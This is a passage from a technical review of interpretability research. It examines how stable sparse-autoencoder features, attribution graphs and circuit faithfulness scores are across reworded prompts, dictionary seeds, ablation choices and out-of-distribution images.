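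Li and colleagues conclude that the features change while the model's activations hardly do. Their evidence is indirect. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful or a sentence is positive. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The model's summaries of the texts also rarely reflected the added token. These checks show that a broad property of the text is still present, but a probe reads only one direction. The activations may have moved a long way in other directions, in which case the SAE's features should change too. Measuring the distance between the activations before and after the attack would help show whether this happened.

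A single token, such as "not", can change what a text means. Li and colleagues assume that meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of edited tokens. This is plausible for most synonyms, but not for tokens that an algorithm has selected for their effect.

### Features close to the cut-off

Some of this turnover may come from the rule that decides which features are active. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest positive scores as coefficients and sets all other coefficients to zero. Suppose k is 16 and the features ranked 16th and 17th have scores of 1.02 and 1.00. If the 16th feature's score falls by 0.03, the two features swap places, so its coefficient drops from 1.02 to 0 and the other feature's rises from 0 to 1.00.

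Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often intervening on a feature in one SAE changes which features the next SAE selects. He used pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Across five public pairs, setting one feature to zero changed the selection in 74 to 89% of cases, and weakening it by a tenth did so in 19 to 25%. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in the coefficients. In an SAE that keeps all positive scores (a ReLU SAE), the share was 5%, because a feature that crosses zero there has a coefficient close to zero.

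These interventions change features rather than the input, but rewording the input also shifts the scores and can push features across the cut-off in the same way. Gemma's SAEs and Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature. Coefficients can also jump at these thresholds, though Karl Li did not measure how often.

Another of Karl Li's experiments suggests that these jumps affect the model less than they affect the graph. A standard attribution graph holds the selection fixed after an intervention. Li corrected this by adding the predicted change to every score and selecting the top k again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted coefficients fell from 74% to 12% of the true change. He then inserted the predicted coefficients into the model on a subject-verb agreement task. There the corrected prediction was worse, with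 an average error of 0.285 in the logit difference, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

The features that entered and left implied a change in the activation 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. A change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess, but the patch did not include this change in error. So when features near the cut-off replace one another, the graph can change considerably while the activation it describes changes much less. This result covers one task and one model with 70 million parameters.

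### Attribution graphs for related prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) comes closest to testing attribution graphs on reworded prompts. Birardi and Paulo studied Gemma-2-2B with a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. They mainly aimed to automate grouping features into supernodes, which Ameisen and colleagues had to do by hand.

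For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Fixed rules then assign every feature a role based on where it responds. They classify a feature that always peaks on "Texas" as a Texas detector, and one that peaks on "is" or "the" just before "Austin" as a feature for saying "Austin". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Shifting any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features.

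To test stability, Birardi and Paulo took 97 entities from four kinds of factual question, wrote five differently worded prompts for each entity and built a graph for each prompt. The questions ask for the capital of the state that contains a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company behind a product and the first name of a painter.

| Questions about | Jaccard index | Early layers | Late layers | Shared features in the same supernode |
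|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% |

The first column measures the overlap between graphs for different entities, as the number of comparisons shows, although Birardi and Paulo present it as the overlap between different phrasings. For the states, they report 1,225 pairs, which is exactly the number that 50 entities can form. The index of 0.465 therefore compares, for example, the features for Dallas with those for Oakland. Such graphs should differ even if wording has no effect, because the answers differ. The overlap is well above chance in all four domains, and it is indeed lowest in the late layers, where the model prepares its answer.

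No published study seems to have built attribution graphs for several paraphrases of one prompt and reported how much the graphs overlap. Birardi and Paulo's graphs would be suitable for this. Each entity has five graphs, which gives ten pairs whose prompts differ only in wording. The overlap within these pairs could be compared with the overlap between graphs for different entities in the same wording.

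Individual features reportedly behave consistently when the phrasing changes. A feature's strongest response fell on the same token in 85 to 98% of cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure overlap, since a feature can respond to the same token every time and still fall below the pruning threshold in some of the graphs.

The last column of the table better addresses whether the model does the same thing on related prompts. The Dallas and Oakland graphs shared 148 features, 119 of which belonged to the same supernode in both. These 119 carried about half of the influence on the output in each graph. Of the other 29, 25 changed in a way that fits the new question. For example, 15 moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". Another 55 features appeared only for Dallas and 62 only for Oakland, so the Jaccard index is just 148/265, or 0.56, even though the two graphs have much the same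 structure. This pair was unusually similar, however, and the questions about books had far more mismatches. Nearly 40% of the features shared between two book graphs had roles that didn't correspond, which Birardi and Paulo attribute partly to their method's difficulty with literary names.

Interventions provide some support for the roles. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, and the model named the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 cases. Random sets of features with the same size and layer distribution succeeded in 0.7%. The 72.8% is the best result from trying seven combinations of supernodes and searching for the right strength. With all the relevant supernodes and a fixed strength, the success rate was 31.4%. For painters' first names, it was only 18.9% even after the search. The grouping captures something the model uses, but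 not equally well for every kind of question.

In the same experiments, two very different graphs worked about equally well. For the Dallas prompt, a human annotator had selected 21 features, while the automatic method grouped 458. The Jaccard index of the two sets can't exceed 21/458, or about 0.05. Yet the human selection changed the answer to "Austin" for 38 of 49 other states, and the automatic one did so for 40. Both tests used the automatic groups for the state being suppressed, so only half of the intervention differed.

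### Graphs traced from a concept

An attribution graph normally explains why a model favours a certain next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead use one to explain why a model represents a concept, such as the toxicity of a quotation in a neutral report. They train a linear probe for the concept and trace the graph backwards from the probe's score, a method they call concept-targeted attribution. They apply it to toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

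Even for the same prompt, the graph depends heavily on the choice of target. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, about 190 features appeared only in the concept graph, 347 only in the graph for the next token and 166 in both, a Jaccard index of roughly 0.24. Removing the features found only in the concept graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. When the features found only in the next-token graph were removed, the next token changed every time but the score fell by less than 1. The two graphs therefore differ because they describe different computations, at least for toxicity. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the features found only in the concept graph changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

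Palit and colleagues also compared graphs across 100 prompts per concept and concluded that they vary at the periphery but share a core. The features that best predicted the probe's score occurred 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. These ratios can overstate how widely the features are shared, because a random feature from a large dictionary is active on very few prompts, and even 20 times its rate may be a minority of them. Three of the main truthfulness features each appeared in only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts. Selecting features by how well they predict the score also favours those that recur, since a feature found in one or two prompts can hardly predict the score across all of them.

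Some of the recurring features reflect the dataset more than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment was present in 87 prompts but responded almost equally to positive and negative ones, because it detects the language of film reviews. One reasoning feature responds to phrases that compare two options, such as "formal or casual". This resembles Li and Subramani's result for IOI, where the recurring features encoded the template. A shared core may therefore persist only if the prompts come from the same source.

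The highest overlap that Palit and colleagues report, a Jaccard index of about 0.9, is between two graphs for the same prompt, one traced from a given layer and the other from the layer before, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the input. A high overlap is unsurprising here because both graphs include the features of all earlier layers that contribute to the concept. The paper gives no index for graphs from different prompts about the same concept. The average index between truthfulness and reasoning graphs stayed below 0.07 at every combination of layers.

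### Inputs unlike the dictionary's training data

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations on a particular body of text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this guarantees nothing about its features on other inputs. If reconstruction gets worse, error terms make up more of the graph, as in the last column of the Dallas example and in the scrambled request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues could not trace.

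*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that, in a transformer with 512-dimensional activations, inputs from outside the training distribution activated more features and often had a higher reconstruction error. A graph for such an input would tend to have more nodes but explain less.

Even a modest change of topic can affect the share of error nodes in a graph and how well interventions work. In Birardi and Paulo's graphs, the questions about paintings had the highest share of error nodes (17%), and interventions worked worst on them. They think the errors and the ambiguity of first names like "Claude" both contributed to the poor interventions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the residual-stream error nodes from the circuits of Marks and colleagues severely disrupts the model.

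Other experiments are more favourable to SAEs, though none involved graphs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs reconstruct out-of-distribution images well, and that classifiers based on SAE features often generalised better than those based on the original activations. *SAeUron* (2025) trained an SAE for an image generator on 25 of 50 artistic styles and used its features to make the generator forget a style. This worked in 99.8% of cases for the 25 training styles and 51% for the others. The paper presents the second figure as evidence of generalisation, which is fair because the SAE was not trained on those styles, but a drop of about half is still a serious loss for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour on new inputs.

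Researchers may also miss a suitable feature that exists. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. Some features did this well across several datasets, but the standard search on one dataset didn't find them. A label based on one kind of prompt may therefore not fit the node on another kind, even though the dictionary contains a feature that fits the label better.

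### Another dictionary for the same model

All the comparisons between prompts so far used one dictionary per model. A second dictionary can give a different graph for the same prompt, because SAEs trained from different random starting values learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B. SAEs that differed only in the random seed shared 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs.

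In SAEs with larger dictionaries, a smaller share of features have a match when the SAE is retrained with another seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share was 91.8% for SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. These figures depend on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 between two features' directions.

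Such mismatches limit the overlap between graphs even when the model and the prompt are identical. If 54.5% of the nodes in each graph have a counterpart in the other, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.545/(2 − 0.545), or about 0.37. If 30% do, the limit is about 0.18.

Graphs may do better than this if their most important nodes are also the most reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar one under another seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. But as a group, they often covered the same small set of directions under every seed, which the SAEs divided up differently.

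Karl Li's study appears to be the only one that compares whole graphs between seeds. He trained SAE pairs on Pythia-70M with six seeds, rewrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features from another, and measured how much of the first graph the second could reproduce. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an empty graph. Pairing features one to one scored 0.22, and using combinations scored 0.57. For the part of the graph that connects selected features, combinations scored 0.85, which fell to 0.47 when the second graph was also restricted to features selected from its own SAE.

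Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of this loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. The second SAE thus contained most of what was needed to reproduce the first graph, but some of it was in features that just missed selection. A researcher who sees only the selected features would underestimate how similar the two graphs are.

When all prompts use the same dictionary, the seed can't cause differences between their graphs, but a difference between two wordings might still not appear with another dictionary. If the first wording activates one Texas feature and the second wording another, an SAE trained with a different seed might use a single feature for both, removing the difference. Researchers could repeat the comparison with several dictionaries and keep only the differences that recur, but nobody seems to have done this for attribution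 graphs.

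## Testing a fixed graph on single inputs and worst cases

Published circuits usually come with a faithfulness score averaged over many prompts. A score of 0.87 can mean that the circuit does slightly worse than the model on every prompt, or that it matches the model on 87% of prompts and does nothing on the rest. Anyone explaining the model's answer to a single prompt needs to know which is the case. In 2024, several researchers therefore kept published circuits fixed and tested them more strictly. Later work confirmed some of their findings but traced the most extreme scores to the formula for faithfulness.

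### Searching for the worst prompts

To find the prompts on which a circuit and its model differ most, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three circuits that researchers had found by hand. Two were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The third completes the documentation of Python functions (the docstring task) in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. For a clean prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′, they calculated

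D_KL(M(x) ‖ C(x, x′)),

where M(x) is the model's output and C(x, x′) is the circuit's output when all other edges carry activations from x′. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 counterfactual prompts from the usual templates and tested all million combinations. They did not search for difficult prompts with gradients, as Li and colleagues did in their attacks on SAE features, so even worse cases may exist.

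No sample can rule out a rare prompt with a higher divergence, but it can give an upper bound for a high percentile. Take n independent samples, sort them from lowest to highest and pick the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, slightly above the percentile p of interest. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F(k; n, p) is the binomial probability of at most k successes in n trials. For the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005 and n = 1,049, the rank is 1,044, which is the sixth-highest value. About ten of the 1,049 values should lie above the true percentile, and with 95% probability at least six do, in which case the sixth-highest is a valid bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples if ε is 0.0005, and one prompt in a thousand can still be arbitrarily bad.

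The million combinations are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

| Task | Mean divergence | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

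The worst IOI prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small strongly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them". The counterfactual was "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", where "them" makes sense because Daniel is a third person. The edges outside the circuit therefore seem to have supplied "them", overriding the circuit's own answer. The circuit also predicted "them" in seven of the next nine pairs.

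Something similar happened on the docstring task, where seven of the ten worst pairs had the same counterfactual. That counterfactual contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" in all seven pairs, although the clean prompts didn't mention it. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, as its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst pairs.

The circuits' wrong answers are better evidence of failure than the size of the divergences, which don't always fit the listed outputs. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's most likely token is the correct name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13 from a model that strongly prefers the same name. In one Greater-Than pair, the highest logits of the model and circuit are nearly equal, but the divergence is 5.18. The calculation may have included predictions at earlier tokens, which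 these circuits were not designed to reproduce.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this description, but four of the six use the same sentence, and three of the dataset's eight objects are arguably romantic. In all ten pairs, a man gives something to a woman and the counterfactual contains only men's names. The gender of the names could therefore matter as much as the object, and these pairs can't separate the two effects.

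One could object that the test mixes places and objects freely, whereas the original IOI counterfactuals mention the same place and object as the clean prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the mechanism Wang and colleagues described doesn't depend on the place or the object. When they repeated the test with the original pairing, the average divergence fell, but the worst IOI case rose from 5.57 to 15.47 standard deviations above the mean, partly because the standard deviation was smaller. The circuit's errors are more telling than this increase. In the worst cases, it still confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the counterfactual while the model answered correctly.

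### Different ablations, different scores

These errors suggest that patching does more than remove information, because it also inserts information from another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how much such details affect a circuit's score. They list six choices:

- the units of the graph, such as heads, neurons or features
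- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement values
- the token positions
- whether to destroy clean activations or restore them in a run on the counterfactual prompt
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices in the same way.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated whole heads, replacing their activations with averages, although they describe the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from single counterfactual prompts instead of averages, or when they ignored token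 positions. Across these variants, the same circuit scored both above 100% and below 0%.

Testing edges doesn't always raise the score, and it lowered the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. A component-level test leaves extra connections intact, and these can support or oppose the correct answer.

The second example is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with average activations, its accuracy was about one third, the same as random guessing. When they used activations from a counterfactual prompt instead, accuracy fell to 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with counterfactual activations but did far better with average ones. This doesn't refute the original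 work, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than find a complete circuit.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from one of the tiny compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. The model calculates the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, and one edge carries only token positions. These are the same in the clean and counterfactual prompts, so patching doesn't change them and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing the activations with zeros removes the position information, which makes the edge look essential.

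Conmy and colleagues had treated the graph required under zero ablation as correct, even when ACDC used patching. Miller and colleagues instead used the graph required under patching and ablated edges throughout. ACDC and two other algorithms then recovered the correct graph perfectly for both compiled models. This corrects the earlier interpretation that counterfactual activations had led ACDC to a wrong graph, since the graph it found was correct under patching.

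The same reasoning applies to IOI. When the replacement values are averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between the names, but when they are zeros, it also has to include whatever makes the model expect a name. This is a good reason for scores to depend on the replacement values, but it doesn't justify testing whole heads when the circuit is made of edges. The dependence also complicates transfer tests, because new prompts often need new counterfactuals, and a lower score may be due to those rather than the circuit.

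Scores also varied widely between prompts under the same ablation. For IOI, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit was consistently more faithful on sentences that name the subject first (BABA) than on those that name the indirect object first (ABBA). This fits Franco and colleagues' later finding that GPT-2 small relies partly on different signals for the two orders.

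### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. They tested two compiled transformers and four circuits discovered in trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after "A B … A".

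The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's score on a random prompt, the condition is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1.

The circuit must beat the model on roughly 40 to 60% of the prompts. In the independence test, the researchers patch the circuit and check whether the scores from the rest of the model are still statistically related to the full model's scores. In the minimality test, they remove single edges from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in its score. For comparison, they add random paths that they assume are superfluous and remove edges from those. An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect doesn't stand out from at least 90% of these comparisons.

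| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is a poor guide to single prompts because it does not take into account the size of the differences. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.59 wherever the model has 3.60 would fail, while one that is 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the others would pass. A pass also only means that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

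The discovered circuits did better in comparisons with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But even a random circuit that large can easily lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit will contain all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The result shows that the discovered circuits contain important edges, but not that they explain the behaviour completely.

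Replacing activations throughout the model with counterfactual ones did less damage than replacing only those in the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for the attention heads of the IOI circuit.

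Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth from the IOI circuit with little effect on average faithfulness. These edges may still matter on rare prompts, which hardly affect the average. Pruning a circuit by its average performance can therefore cause rare failures that a search for worst cases would find.

### Dividing by a small effect

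In 2026, Wu and colleagues returned to the large differences between prompts that Miller and colleagues had reported. They define the unfaithfulness of a circuit on a single prompt as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|,

where Q_model is the change in the metric from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in the full model, and Q_circuit is the same change in the circuit. One might expect U to vary because an averaged circuit suits some prompts better than others. But it varied greatly even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for every prompt.

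Agreement sentences in GPT-2 small illustrate this. The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while larger circuits reached about 80. Adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model, so an increase this large suggests a problem with the unfaithfulness measure.

The invented numbers below show how it can arise.

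| Prompt | Q_model | Q_circuit | Absolute gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| Weak effect | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 20 |

The circuit is equally far from the model on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness U is 500 times as high on the second because the model's output hardly differs between the clean prompt and the counterfactual. On that prompt, a tiny circuit with an effect of 0.00073 would have a U of 0.27, and a larger one with an effect of 0.081 would have a U of 80. The tiny circuit scores better because its effect, like the model's, is close to zero.

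A good score on one prompt can also be a coincidence, since a circuit can match the model's output on that prompt and behave quite differently on others. For single prompts, Wu and colleagues therefore also use a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the highest value of U among circuits of the given size or larger.

Division by a small number only partly explains the result. If every edge's contribution shrank by the same proportion on prompts with a weak effect, the gap and Q_model would shrink together and U would stay the same. Wu and colleagues found that the most important edges change more than the others, which they call selective contribution scaling. Suppose that on a strong prompt the circuit's edges contribute 0.45 and the omitted edges 0.05, so the circuit misses 10% of the total. If the same groups contribute 0.03 and 0.02 on a weak prompt, the circuit misses 40%, even though the gap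 has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02.

This explains why Wu and colleagues consider most of the variation benign. Across templates for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, prompts with a small Q_model generally had a high U but a small absolute gap. An extreme U therefore usually means there was little behaviour to explain, not that an important edge is missing. The evidence comes from two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. On Greater-Than, the gap first rose with Q_model and then fell, and the researchers excluded the prompts with the largest effects from that correlation.

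Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores much higher if one calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages the percentages, rather than averaging the logit differences first and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues had done. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging the logit differences first because this gives little weight to prompts with weak effects.

However, errors in opposite directions can then cancel. In the table above, both columns of effects add up to 0.501, so the circuit would appear perfectly faithful despite being wrong on both prompts. The average of the two values of U is about 10, which is just as misleading. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the model's effects avoids both problems and gives 0.04/0.501, or about 0.08.

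### Failures with a large effect

The division can explain the outliers of tens of thousands of per cent that Miller and colleagues saw. It is less likely to explain the wide spread in the middle half of their scores, because GPT-2 small rarely scores the two names almost equally on IOI prompts. Selective contribution scaling could account for part of that spread.

Division by a small model effect can't explain the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because the KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect. Wu and colleagues avoided the KL divergence in their main results because it becomes infinite if rounding reduces a token's probability to zero, but the divergences for the IOI circuit are all finite. The model also clearly preferred one of the two names in all ten of the worst pairs, with a logit difference above 3.9 in each, compared with an average of 3.56 in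 the original IOI experiments.

The logit difference would miss some of these failures because it compares only the two names. In one of the pairs for Tiffany and Sean, the circuit's first choice was "them", but "Tiffany" was third and "Sean" was not among the top three, so the circuit was right by the usual IOI metric. Whether "them" counts as a failure depends on whether the circuit should explain the model's whole prediction or only its choice between the names. The cases with the original pairing in which the circuit repeated the subject are failures either way, because the choice of the other name is what the circuit should explain.

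Another large failure is the agreement example from Wu and colleagues, in which the circuit for one sentence favoured the wrong verb form on another. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small gave singular verbs a total probability 0.12 higher than plural ones. The circuit for this prompt reduced the difference to 0.07, while the circuit for the other sentence changed it to −0.22. That second result is 0.34 below the model's, a gap far too large for a small denominator to explain.

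## Graphs found again on out-of-distribution data

Rewording an IOI sentence or choosing rarer words keeps the inputs fairly close to those used to find the circuit. Inputs to image classifiers can shift much further, for example from clear photographs to blurred ones, cartoons or objects in unusual surroundings. Some researchers try to make circuit discovery stable enough that a circuit found on one dataset still holds on another. Others accept that the graph changes and use the size of the change to predict how well a network will do on new data.

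### Discovery by repeated votes

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for selecting nodes based on the instability of circuits. The method works with any circuit discovery algorithm. In the main experiment, the researchers looked for the parts of ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier, that recognise a single class of the ImageNet photo collection, such as crocodiles. The nodes are 3,840 channels, each responding to one kind of visual pattern, and the underlying algorithm keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer.

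1. Take 50 images of the class and delete each one with probability p = 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each node enters the circuit.
4. Keep a node if its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ = 0.95, drop it if the rate is below 0.05, and otherwise leave it undecided. A statistical test allows for the limited number of repetitions, so that all the decisions hold with 99.9% confidence.

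The final circuit omits the undecided nodes. For digital watches, these nodes mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Omitting the nodes made the circuit 34% smaller and improved its accuracy by 26%.

The rule could wrongly remove nodes where a network has interchangeable paths. Suppose an algorithm keeps only one of two equivalent nodes in each run, and picks each half the time. Both then have an inclusion rate of 0.5, and the rule removes both from the circuit, although the network needs at least one. This is more likely with a sequential algorithm such as ACDC than with the channel scores used here, which rate each node separately.

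### What the certificate covers

The certificate concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image. Anani and colleagues guarantee that every decided node keeps its status on any dataset within r edits of the original, with

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so r = 1.

The formula follows from counting the subsamples that an edit leaves unchanged. Replacing one image does not affect the subsamples without that image, which make up 60% of the total. The inclusion rate can therefore change by at most 0.4, so a node with a rate above 0.95 stays above 0.55 and keeps its majority. After r edits, the unchanged share is p^r, and the node keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula.

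This argument shows that a node's majority holds, but a node needs a rate above 0.95 to enter the circuit. Replacing one image could lower a node's rate from 0.96 to 0.56, which would leave the node undecided and remove it from the newly discovered circuit. A node with a rate of 0.94 could also rise above the threshold and enter it. Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority vote on a decided node does not flip, although they claim that the certified circuit itself provably stays the same.

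The certificate can't cover a new distribution. A new distribution replaces all n images, so the certificate would need r to be at least n, which requires

pⁿ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

The left side is the probability that a subsample contains no images. The right side is above 0.5 because τ is below 1. For any choice of p and τ, more than half of the subsamples would therefore have to be empty, and the vote would mainly reflect what the algorithm returns when it has no data.

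Some of the certificates for language models come close to this limit. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 edits on datasets of 100 prompts, with p = 0.99. About 37% of the subsamples should then be empty, and another 37% should contain a single prompt. The vote then mostly selects edges that recur across single-prompt circuits, much as Li and Subramani's reuse measure does for components. Larger datasets avoid this problem, but the same radius covers a smaller share of the data. With 1,000 images per class and the same p, each subsample contains about ten images, but 59 edits affect only 6% of the dataset.

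Anani and colleagues regard stability under edits as a prerequisite for generalisation to new distributions. Even if they are right, stability doesn't guarantee generalisation, because a channel that responds to mud can get every vote if all 50 crocodiles are lying in mud.

### ImageNet circuits on other images

Whether certified circuits work on new distributions is therefore an empirical question. Anani and colleagues tested the unchanged ImageNet circuits on four other collections. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual surroundings, poses and weather. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded images (here blurred ones), and ImageNet-O contains images of objects that belong to none of the network's classes. The researchers set all channels outside the circuit to zero and measured how often the network still chose the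 circuit's class. The figures in brackets are the share of channels in the circuit.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits have the highest accuracy everywhere, but the test uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labels every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Removing the channels that support other classes biases the network toward doing this. To rule out this explanation for the high accuracy, one would also have to test the crocodile circuit on images of other things, such as lizards and logs.

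High accuracy also doesn't make these circuits good explanations of the network. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right 94% of the time and the full network 7% of the time, so they disagree on at least 87% of the images. The circuits may well contain channels that the network uses to recognise crocodiles, but they don't explain why it fails on these photographs. The ImageNet-O scores are even harder to interpret, because none of the network's classes is correct for those images.

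Anani and colleagues tested whether averaging over many subsamples alone explained the improvement. A circuit of all nodes with an inclusion rate above 0.5 did better than the ordinary circuit but clearly worse than the certified one. The strict threshold therefore accounts for much of the gain, although the proof guarantees only the majority decision. The gain also depends on the architecture. In a vision transformer, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

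For GPT-2 small, the shifted prompts contain distractions, such as "While Nicholas looked around the school, Jennifer talked about the snack" in the middle of an IOI sentence. The certified IOI circuit needed 13% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy on sentences without distractions and 49% on sentences with them. The uncertified circuit needed 30% and 80%. The largest gain in accuracy was on a harder version of IOI, from 85% to 91%, a difference of six of the 100 test prompts. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the certified result is the best of nine combinations of p and τ.

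### Overlap after a second discovery

Anani and colleagues also reran circuit discovery on each of the four image collections and compared the nodes with those of the ImageNet circuits. The median Jaccard index was generally higher for certified circuits than for ordinary ones, and it varied less between classes. The index rose most on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A, where certification also improved accuracy most. They conclude that certified circuits converge on a core that does not depend on the dataset.

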